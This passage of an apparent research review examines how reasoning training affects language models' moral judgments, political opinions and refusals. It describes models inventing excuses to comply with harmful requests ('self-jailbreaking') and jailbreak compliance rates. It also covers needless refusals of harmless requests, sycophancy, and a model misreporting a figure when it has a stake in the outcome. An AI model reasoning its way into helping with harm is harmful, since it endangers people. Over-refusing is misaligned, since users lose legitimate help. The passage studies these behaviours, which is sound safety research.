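*Reasoning Theater*, Esakkiraja and colleagues and Datta and colleagues all studied models that had already had reasoning training, so their results don't show whether the early answers came from that training or from the starting model. Researchers could test this by using forced answering, with no reasoning trace, on both a reasoning-trained model and its starting model. If both gave the same immediate answers and thinking rarely changed them, the elaboration view would be right about those questions.

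## Moral verdicts, opinions and the reasons given for them

The elaboration view looks most plausible on moral and political questions. RLVR doesn't score opinions, and a model can't check an opinion the way it can check a sum, so thinking might only supply reasons for a verdict the model was already likely to give.

### Five hybrid models on 100 moral scenarios

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five hybrid models 100 moral scenarios, with thinking off and with light thinking settings. The scenarios included trolley problems (such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), harmless violations of taboos, and current disputes such as autonomous weapons. For each scenario, the model gave a yes/no verdict, chose the ethical framework behind it from six options, and then gave its reasons in two or three sentences.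 The options included utilitarian (judging acts by their effects on everyone's welfare) and deontological (judging them by duties and rules).

Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
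| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking changed about 5% of the verdicts overall, but the models are hard to compare because the amount of thinking varied so much. Claude used only 33 tokens, a sentence or two, so we can't infer much from its single changed verdict about the effect of longer thinking. The two models that thought longest also changed the most verdicts, but Gemini used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Gemini was also compared at minimal and low thinking, rather than with thinking off and on.

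Some verdicts may have stayed the same because the models had memorized them. Philosophers have written about trolley problems for decades, and all five models gave the same verdict on the classic case and called it utilitarian.

Thinking may have made some models more even-handed. Ten of the cases came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, age or religion. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten cases with thinking off and in one with thinking on. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the number fell from two to one. If these small changes are real, they fit the access view, since the models would be more consistently applying a standard they already held. But thinking didn't make verdicts more consistent in general. When Madur reworded ten other scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each gave the same verdict on both wordings of all ten scenarios with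 thinking off, but of only nine with thinking on.

### Whether thinking changes reasons more than verdicts

In all five models, the framework changed more often than the verdict. Madur concludes that reasoning "more often re-labels the rationale than changes the verdict", as the elaboration view predicts.

However, a label with six options has more room to change than a yes/no verdict. When two frameworks support the same verdict, a model can be uncertain between the frameworks but certain of the verdict. The framework labels also varied more by chance. Among three answers from the same model in the same mode, the framework differed on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and the verdict differed on 0 to 7.

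This much variation could produce many of the changes in the table. Suppose a model is unsure of the framework on 30 scenarios, and on each of them gives one label two-thirds of the time and another label one-third of the time. Three answers would disagree on about 20 of the 30, which is within the range Madur observed. The majority of three answers would be the more common label with probability

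(2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27 ≈ 0.74

Two separate majorities would then differ with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.38. The framework would appear to change on about 12 of the 100 scenarios even if thinking had no effect. If the verdict were equally uncertain on only six scenarios, it would appear to change on about two.

The label is also only the model's description of its reasons. To check it, Madur counted words associated with each framework in the thinking traces or in the summaries that providers return. The most common framework in the trace matched the label at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The Claude figure comes from only 25 traces, because most of its short summaries contained none of the words. A changed label may therefore reflect different wording rather than different reasons.

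Madur's results are weak evidence that thinking changes reasons more than verdicts. Comparing two batches of answers in the same mode would give better evidence, because it would show how many changes to expect by chance. Madur recommends at least ten answers per scenario for any follow-up.

### The scenarios on which models disagree

Thinking could affect verdicts more on hard cases than it does on average. With thinking off, the five models all agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed with thinking off, compared with 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement rose on ten of the 21 scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

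This may not mean that thinking leads models towards a shared answer, because Madur selected the 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed with thinking off. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would tend to rise in a second round of answers even without thinking. The models had all agreed on the other 79 scenarios, so agreement there could only fall, and on four of them one model broke from the consensus when it thought. Over all 100 scenarios, the share of pairs that agreed rose only from about 90.4% to 91.5%.

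The statistical evidence is weak too. The increase on the disputed scenarios has a *p*-value of 0.026, so if thinking had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 2.6% of the time. But Madur made about 20 comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be 1 − 0.974²⁰ ≈ 41%. On the same scenarios, a second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36.

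### Intuitions, rules and consequences

A 2025 workshop paper, *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, reports a clearer shift. On taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI, models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions, while models with reasoning tended to make choices based on consequences or rules, sometimes at the expense of autonomy or privacy.

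The paper's abstract gives no figures and names no models. It describes the comparison once as fast answers against explicit reasoning and once as "non-reasoning models" against "reasoning-enabled models", so it is unclear whether the weights were the same. If they weren't, any difference in training could explain the shift. *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?* (2025) has the same problem. It found that DeepSeek-R1 was more inclined to act in dilemmas than Qwen-1.5-14B and Llama3-8B, two older models without reasoning training.

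"Consequences or rules" also covers both of the main rival theories in ethics, so the result is a move away from intuition rather than towards one theory. Madur's models didn't move towards a single theory either. With thinking on, DeepSeek chose the utilitarian label 48% of the time, up from 43%, and GPT-5.5 chose both the utilitarian and deontological labels slightly more often, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

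A model may give different kinds of moral reasons before and after it answers. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) classified the reasons in models' reasoning traces and in the explanations they wrote after answering. The models favoured duties in their traces and put more weight on consequences in their later explanations. Anyone who compares a trace with a later explanation could therefore find different reasons even if the model's moral views were the same.

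### Predicting other people's answers

Surveys allow a larger test, but in the best available one, models predict other people's answers rather than give their own. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three open-weight models information about 500 participants in a long-running German survey and had the models predict each person's answers to 183 further questions. Thinking changed each model's average accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

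Only one of the three models, Gemma 4, used the same weights with and without thinking. Qwen 3 and Ministral 3 each had separate instruction-tuned and reasoning versions, so their results mix the effects of thinking and training. Thinking barely changed Gemma's average accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points when the prompt summarized the person's earlier answers and raised it by about 1.2 points when the prompt included them in full.

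Average accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. With thinking on, Gemma's predictions varied more from person to person, and the correlation between predicted and actual answers rose by 0.036. Gemma got somewhat better at predicting who would score higher, even though its predictions were no closer on average. This suggests that thinking helped it use the details it had about each person. The result is little evidence about Gemma's own opinions, which the task didn't measure.

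### Which stage of training sets opinions

None of these studies shows what reasoning training did to the models' opinions, because none compares a model before and after that training. Research on other stages of training gives some idea of what to expect.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. They asked each version 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Most of the change came during fine-tuning, often very early. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic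 dataset in which 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and hardly raised that of a neutral one. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

Preference training with standard data usually changed the models' opinions less, but some changes were larger than the "minimal" ones Bhatia and colleagues describe. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and another by 0.27, more than Alpaca had changed views on immigration. The researchers attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually expressed similar values. They then built pairs of responses that took opposite sides. With these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, raised support on immigration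 by 0.53. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, hardly changed it, probably because of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

The rewards in RLVR on mathematics problems depend even less on a model's opinions, so these results suggest that it would change opinions little. However, the penalty may not always keep a model close to its starting point, because developers sometimes reset the reference copy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Distillation is more likely to change opinions because it is a form of supervised fine-tuning, the stage that changed them most.

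Some political leanings appear even earlier. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the positions in models' training data with the models' own positions on eight policy issues. They found a correlation of 0.88, which was already present in most raw models and remained after later training. The correlation could remain even if fine-tuning changes opinions as much as Bhatia and colleagues found, because a model could become more neutral on every issue and still support environmental protection more strongly than, say, strict limits on migration.

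### Reinforcement learning that rewards opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, among the post-training methods they studied in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three raw models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

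All five training sequences began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. For each trained model, the researchers calculated

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democrats' answer, and the model then sides with Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 10. Its agreement with Democrats is 0.9, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

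On questions that the training data covered, all five sequences amplified the imbalance, but the two that ended in GRPO did so least. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO has little to learn from once a model almost always gives the same answer. The result doesn't necessarily make reinforcement learning a fairer way to train, because the models had trained on balanced data and were mostly neutral before the last stage, so a method that changed them less would also leave them closer to neutral.

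The same limitation can make an existing preference hard to remove. Liu and colleagues took models with various political leanings and tried to restore neutrality with further training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture always worked. For some models, the sequences that included GRPO failed with every mixture. GRPO can only reward answers that the model produces, so it can't reinforce the other group's answer if the model never gives it.

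When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with each group roughly matched that group's share of the training data, so reasoning reduced the amplification. They still learned a preference, because their agreement with a group rose as its share increased. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write the reasoning chains for this setting, so the result may not carry over to models trained to reason with RLVR.

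This experiment rewarded particular opinions. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly used GRPO to reward Qwen3-4B-Base for choices that fitted a chosen moral framework. Rewarding utilitarian or deontological choices moved the model towards them, even on new scenarios that mentioned no framework, but rewarding virtue ethics had no such effect. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a model's moral choices when it rewards particular ones. Neither experiment shows the effect of rewarding only correct answers to mathematics problems.

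### Moral choices before and after RLVR

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It measures how often a model chooses an action it would judge wrong. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. Asked in the third person what Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose to report the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

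A model might choose differently in the two roles even without the temptation. Each scenario therefore has a twin without the incentive, and the effect of the incentive is

*E* = (*p*_act − *p*_judge) − (*p*_act,twin − *p*_judge,twin)

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to the wrong option, as the person acting or as an observer. On the scenarios where OLMo-3 was most tempted, these averaged 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16, so *E* is about 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06.

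Reblitz-Richardson also measured the effect after each stage of OLMo-3's training, using 586 scenarios that were not selected for temptation. Here the model had to reply with only a letter in both roles. The first row below is the difference between acting and judging when there was no incentive, and the other rows are *E*. Tulu 3 is another model trained in the same three stages.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
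|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, no incentive | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| OLMo-3, effect of the incentive | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Tulu 3, effect of the incentive | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

RLVR raised the effect of the incentive in OLMo-3 by 0.4 percentage points. Even this may not be a change in values, because RLVR tends to make a model more confident in the answers it already favours, which widens small differences in probability. After adjusting for this, Reblitz-Richardson could no longer distinguish the change from zero. The test can detect large changes, since ordering OLMo-3 to choose the wrong option moved the probability by about 50 percentage points. With no incentive, the clearest change came from DPO, and it remained after the same adjustment.

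Ceron and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning data for OLMo-3's Instruct version is mainly mathematics and code. The small change is therefore evidence that this kind of training can leave a model's immediate moral choices almost as they were. The evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training, so a longer run on a raw model could have a different effect.

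Two other studies of OLMo models point the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and persisted through RLVR. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 2 models assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that reversed the stereotype. The 1-billion-parameter model acquired its bias in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall level stayed about the same through the later stages, including RLVR. However, a preference between two sentences is much narrower than a moral view, and the model did no reasoning before the comparison.

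The letter-only answers in the OLMo-3 comparison also leave out thinking, so they show the effect of training only when thinking is off. Thinking affects these choices. Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 reason about what was at stake before acting, and both chose the wrong option less often than after an equally long task unrelated to morality. This moved their actions closer to their own judgments, which the elaboration view doesn't predict.

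The improvement depended on the rules in the scenario. In a separate set of cases, where following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, thinking still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b towards following the rule. In Llama 3.1, the effect was about a seventh as large as before, and the model moved towards contacting the person who could give approval.

RLVR could have made this effect of thinking stronger or weaker without changing the immediate answers. Researchers could test this by asking OLMo-3 to reason about the same scenarios before and after RLVR and comparing how much the reasoning changes its choices.

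### Opinions passed on through mathematics

Distillation can change a model's opinions even when the training data contains none. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B models to favour one group or the other, then used them as teachers. The teachers answered 5,000 arithmetic questions from GSM8K, or 5,000 questions from one of two other benchmarks that don't ask for opinions. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on these answers.

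Students of teachers with opposite preferences each leaned towards their own teacher's side. This happened with every benchmark, including the arithmetic problems, and with students from the Qwen and OLMo families as well as Llama. It also extended to survey questions that the teachers' opinion training hadn't covered.

The teachers were selected for their contrasting preferences, so an ordinary reasoning model would probably pass on weaker preferences. But a reasoning model distilled only from its teacher's solutions to mathematics problems could still pick up some of the teacher's political opinions.

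## Refusals of harmful requests

Reasoning training can also affect whether a model helps someone commit a crime. Developers use instruction tuning and preference training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, while training on mathematics problems rewards neither refusing nor helping. If reasoning training changed only how a model argues, the model should refuse the same requests as before.

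### Recognizing harm and helping anyway

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning training consisted mainly of mathematics, science, puzzles and code. They gave the models the 313 plainly harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-5 rated each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Any answer rated above 1 counted as compliance, even if it was mostly unhelpful and contained only one useful detail. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests before reasoning training and 60–95% after it.

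The reasoning models could still tell that the requests were harmful. When asked to classify them as safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time. This test is easy to pass, because a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence from Qwen3-4B, whose activations clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones whether thinking was on or off.

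A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. Yong and Bach call their finding self-jailbreaking because the model produces its own excuse for complying. In a typical trace, the model identifies the request as illegal, then supposes that the user is a student, a novelist or a security professional, although the request doesn't mention this. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also correctly described the request as harmful. This figure is high partly because Yong and Bach had GPT-5 find the cases by looking for models that recognized the harm and rationalized it.

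Only 20–60% of the compliant answers came after an excuse of this kind. The model gave the rest without one, so self-jailbreaking can't fully explain why it complied.

The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B, the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples. After the fine-tuning, the model complied with 80.2% of the harmful requests. The evidence about RLVR is much weaker. Yong and Bach list two models as trained by reinforcement learning alone, but one, Nvidia's ProRL model, started from a distilled model. Huan and colleagues trained the other from a raw version of Qwen3, which hadn't been through the stages that teach refusal. The results therefore mainly concern training on reasoning traces.

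### A shift before the thinking begins

To see what had changed inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach looked for a compliance direction in the activations of its starting model. They gave the starting model 100 safety-related questions, such as how to kill a computer process, with system prompts that told it either to help with everything or to refuse everything. They then compared its activations in the two conditions. The compliance score at layer *l* is

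⟨*h*ₗ, *v*ₗ⟩ / ‖*V*‖

where *h*ₗ is the activation, *v*ₗ is the compliance direction at that layer, and ‖*V*‖ is the length of all the layers' directions joined into one vector. At the last token of a harmful request, the starting model's score was strongly negative and s1.1-7B's was strongly positive. Training had therefore tilted the model towards helping before it wrote a word of its trace.

The reasoning trace then pushed the model further toward compliance. Yong and Bach found a second direction, for perceived harm, using system prompts that controlled whether the model called a question safe or unsafe. In 102 traces that they had checked by hand, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. To test whether the excuse itself caused these changes, they had the model rewrite the sentence at the same point in the trace until it no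 longer contained an excuse. The compliance score then changed by only −0.2 and the perceived-harm score by +0.1. The two directions are almost independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so the fall in perceived harm isn't just the rise in compliance measured again.

The rewriting experiment measured only activations, but a steering experiment gives some evidence about final answers. After an excuse, s1.1-7B usually outlined how to carry out the request (about 90% of the time). When Yong and Bach pushed its activations back towards perceived harm after the excuse, it refused more often, and stronger pushes increased refusals further. The model's representation of harm can therefore still produce a refusal.

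Yong and Bach measured all of these compliance rates with thinking limited to 500 tokens, although they allowed up to 8,000 in their mathematics and science tests. With more tokens, a model might have reconsidered its excuse or found a new one, so the compliance rates could be higher or lower after longer thinking. The limit can't explain the shift in the compliance score, because that shift was present before the thinking began.

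### How mathematics can weaken refusals

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on mathematics and measured how often they gave harmful answers before and after. The rate rose by an average of about 1 percentage point after training on bare calculations, 1 point after the competition problems of MATH500, and 5 points after the school arithmetic of GSM8K. These increases are far smaller than those Yong and Bach reported. Yan and colleagues scored answers more strictly, counting one as harmful only if it scored at least 3 out of 5, and used different requests and training examples.

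The paper concludes that harder problems do more damage. But it ranks GSM8K as the hardest set because its solutions take several steps, although most models score much lower on MATH500. The number of steps, or the style of the solutions, may matter more than difficulty.

In a control experiment by Yan and colleagues, exposure to mathematical text alone didn't increase harmful answers. They built a training set with the same questions, but the model only had to copy out earlier text. Training on this set lowered the rate of harmful answers by 0.05 points, while training on the version that required reasoning raised it by 5.27 points.

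The effect also depends on the kind of reasoning in the training solutions. The researchers had a model edit the solutions to include shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation of a first idea without rechecking it, or following only part of the instructions. After training on these solutions, harmful answers rose by an average of about 15 points. After training on solutions rewritten to remove the shortcuts, they rose by about 2 points, and in five of the eight models they fell. In Mixtral-8x7B, however, they rose by 29 points even with the shortcuts removed.

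Yan and colleagues suggest that mathematics and refusal compete for the same neurons. They identified the neurons most strongly associated with refusal and switched them off. Harmful answers rose by 13.26 points on average, while switching off random neurons lowered them by 2.19. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for random neurons. To track the competition during training, they combined two changes in these neurons:

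RAS = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* measures how much the activations shrink on harmful requests, and *b* measures how much they grow on mathematics problems. The reciprocal activation shift (RAS) is high only if both *a* and *b* are high. If both are 0.4, RAS is 0.4, but if *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.05, RAS is only 0.09.

Across eight versions of Qwen3-4B saved during training, RAS had a correlation of 0.89 with the increase in harmful answers. The average correlation across four models was 0.65 for the refusal neurons and 0.06 for random ones. This suggests that the refusal neurons have a special role, and that the correlation isn't just a coincidence between two quantities that both drift steadily during training. The correlation was weak in Phi3.5-Mini, at 0.30.

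### Forgetting or a new disposition

Yan and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages an older skill. Yong and Bach think the cause is different, because the models can still identify harmful requests but then generate arguments for helping with them.

The disagreement is partly about what the models have supposedly forgotten. They can still recognize harmful requests, but they may have lost the habit of refusing them. Earlier studies cited by Yong and Bach found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even in models that don't write thinking traces, so a model can lose the habit without writing justifications for complying. Losing the habit would also explain why the compliance score had already shifted at the end of the prompt.

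To restore refusals, Yong and Bach trained s1.1-7B again from its starting model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 ordinary ones. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of performance in mathematics and science. A similar procedure lowered a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. These results suggest that a model can learn to reason without losing its refusals.

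But in about 37% of the repaired model's safe responses, the trace still contained an excuse for complying, even though the model refused. Its compliance score had fallen, so the repair seems to have restored the habit of refusing without stopping the excuses.

The excuses look more like a new disposition. Yong and Bach did not come across phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in the training data for s1.1, so the model probably didn't copy them. It could have learned to consider several interpretations of a mathematics problem and then applied the same habit to people's motives. But the starting model might make the same excuses if it thought for as long. Researchers could check by having the starting model reason step by step about the same requests and counting its excuses.

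On either explanation, the model behaves differently but still classifies the requests the same way. This contradicts the elaboration view's premise about behavior. Better access to stored knowledge also wouldn't explain why the model lost its habit of refusing.

### Refusals with thinking on and off

Thinking affects refusals much less than these differences between models might suggest. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most disguised to get past refusals, and thousands of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

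As with answers to factual questions, a linear probe on the model's activations at the first token of the trace could predict whether the model would eventually refuse or comply, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. A probe given only the token's identity did hardly better than chance. In the prompt, the signal was weak until the last few tokens, where it rose sharply.

Ri and colleagues then cut traces off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each unfinished trace. If a share *q* of the answers are refusals, the variation among them is

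4*q*(1 − *q*)

This measure of variation is 0 if all eight answers agree and 0.44 if one differs, and it would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin toss. It was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. The paper concludes that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. That doesn't quite follow if, as the description suggests, the models answered directly from the unfinished traces. A model could refuse every time at one point and comply every time at a later one, and the variation would be zero at both.

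In a more direct comparison, the researchers drew 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and took the majority outcome in each mode. The two modes had the same outcome for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models helped with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, while the gpt-oss model did the opposite.

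Changes of direction within a trace also had little effect. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. To measure the effect of a switch, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from the trace as it stood before the switch and 100 from after it. For 71–92% of switches, the difference wasn't statistically significant, though a standard test on samples of this size can miss differences of up to about 14 percentage points. Of the switches with a significant effect, 87–98% moved the answers in the direction of the switch. These models therefore do sometimes deliberate about safety, but rarely.

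Other comparisons of the two modes give conflicting results on whether thinking makes models safer. Yan and colleagues found that all four Qwen3 models they tested gave more harmful answers with thinking on.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 15.39% | 22.94% |
| 8B | 9.76% | 15.72% |
| 32B | 7.63% | 23.12% |
| 30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% |

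They attribute part of the difference to certain attention heads in Qwen3-4B. With thinking off, these heads attend strongly to the empty reasoning trace just before the model answers, and disabling them weakened the refusal signal in the model's activations. With thinking on, the heads attend elsewhere.

*SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but made the mid-sized ones safer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found changes of at most 1.5 points in how often Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B openly declined requests. These studies used different requests and scoring, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

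*You Shouldn't Have Asked* also includes a result that fits the elaboration view. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gave fewer refusals without a reason (8.9%, down from 18.3%) and more with an ethical reason (82.9%, up from 75.4%), but its decisions hardly changed. The other three models didn't follow this pattern.

### How both comparisons can be right

Reasoning training can greatly weaken a model's refusals even if turning thinking on changes few of them, because the model uses the trained weights whether thinking is on or off. A probe on the first token would then predict most outcomes correctly, because training would already have changed which requests the model refuses.

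Yong and Bach's compliance score shows this kind of shift in s1.1-7B. Ri and colleagues studied different models, all of which had already undergone reasoning training, and did not establish which stage of training produces the early signal. Their results therefore don't rule out a large effect of reasoning training.

### Training models to reason about safety rules

Models might deliberate about safety if developers trained them to. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason in its trace about how they apply to a request. This should help the model recognize both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI reported both improvements in its o-series models.

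Yong and Bach's repair is a small version of the same idea. Its 50 examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples that reason from AI companies' usage policies. Adding them during training also helped against disguised requests, though less, cutting s1.1-7B's compliance on a large collection of jailbreaks from 90.7% to 19.7%. RECAP, a method that teaches models to learn from flawed reasoning, did better still for Llama models, with compliance of 0.3% on StrongREJECT and 11.3% on the jailbreaks. Yong and Bach's main tests of the repair covered harmful requests and reasoning ability, so the repaired model might just have become more likely to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

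Ri and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning their four models on STAR-1 and measuring both kinds of error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, offers a way to separate a model's ability to distinguish the requests from its general readiness to refuse:

*d*′ = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

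where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the model refuses both kinds equally often, and higher values mean it distinguishes them better. The *d*′ values below follow from Ri and colleagues' percentages.

| Model | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% | 0.43 → 0.34 |
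| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% | 0.26 → 0.28 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 0.76 → 0.47 |

The training mostly made the first three models more likely to refuse. After training, Qwen3-8B helped with half as many harmful requests but refused more than seven times as many harmless ones, and it was slightly worse at telling the two kinds apart. In gpt-oss-20b, the training removed much of the existing caution.

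RAPO, a training method that rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request, made two of the four models tested better at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It raised *d*′, which measures how well a model's refusals separate the two kinds of request, from 0.43 to 0.78 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 in Olmo-3-7B-Think. In the other two models, *d*′ fell below zero, which means that they refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that the six methods they tested, including RAPO, generally reduce either harmful answers or needless refusals at the expense of increasing the other. That is too pessimistic about RAPO, although no method worked reliably across all four models.

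STAR-1 is also a limited test of deliberative alignment, because OpenAI's method includes reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. OpenAI used that method on gpt-oss-20b. Before any further training, gpt-oss-20b had the highest *d*′ of the four models and was the only one that became more cautious with thinking on, as supporters of the method would expect. But the models differ in many other ways, and gpt-oss-20b still refused 44.9% of the harmless requests.

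The training did change how early a probe could predict the outcome. After fine-tuning on traces from outside sources, as in STAR-1, the first-token probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while the number of switches that affected the answer stayed about the same. Methods that trained a model on its own traces preserved the early signal and made these switches rarer. Inserting safety reminders into the trace, without any training, had a similar drawback. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, one kind of reminder cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised needless refusals from 21.2% to 49.1%.

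### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers measure refusals before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards. These results could show how thinking affects refusals in much larger models, but Anthropic no longer reports separate figures for thinking on and off. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 combines the two for models that offer both, and Fable 5.1 itself always has thinking enabled. The figures below come from single requests in seven languages, without a system prompt.

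| Model | Harmful requests answered harmlessly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |

Both error rates are far lower than in Ri and colleagues' tests, but those tests used requests chosen to be difficult. A few sentences of instructions can affect the error rates more than the differences between these models do. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

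The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 card did distinguish the modes. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that card, the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests overall, and more with extended thinking than without. Ri and colleagues found the opposite in three of their four models.

A current model can also recognize a harmful request and still partly help with it in the same answer. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. In one case, it declined to name a dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's reviewers saw something similar in longer conversations, where the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

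## Cooperation, reward-seeking and other habits of choice

Reasoning training can also give a model habits it didn't have before, such as keeping money it would once have shared, or gaming a test. But a changed choice on one task doesn't show a new disposition, which is a stable tendency. Three tests help to tell the two apart:

- The changed choice recurs across settings, such as other tasks and wordings.
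- It appears where training didn't reward it.
- It survives when thinking is off, so it doesn't depend on arguments the model writes out on the spot.

A choice that passes all three tests is new only if the starting model didn't already make it. The loss of refusals in s1.1-7B passes the third test because the model's activations had shifted towards compliance before it began to think. But a real habit, such as looking for the most profitable move, could work only through thinking. A choice that fails the third test may therefore still reflect a new disposition, although the failure makes the access view harder to rule out.

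### Cooperation games

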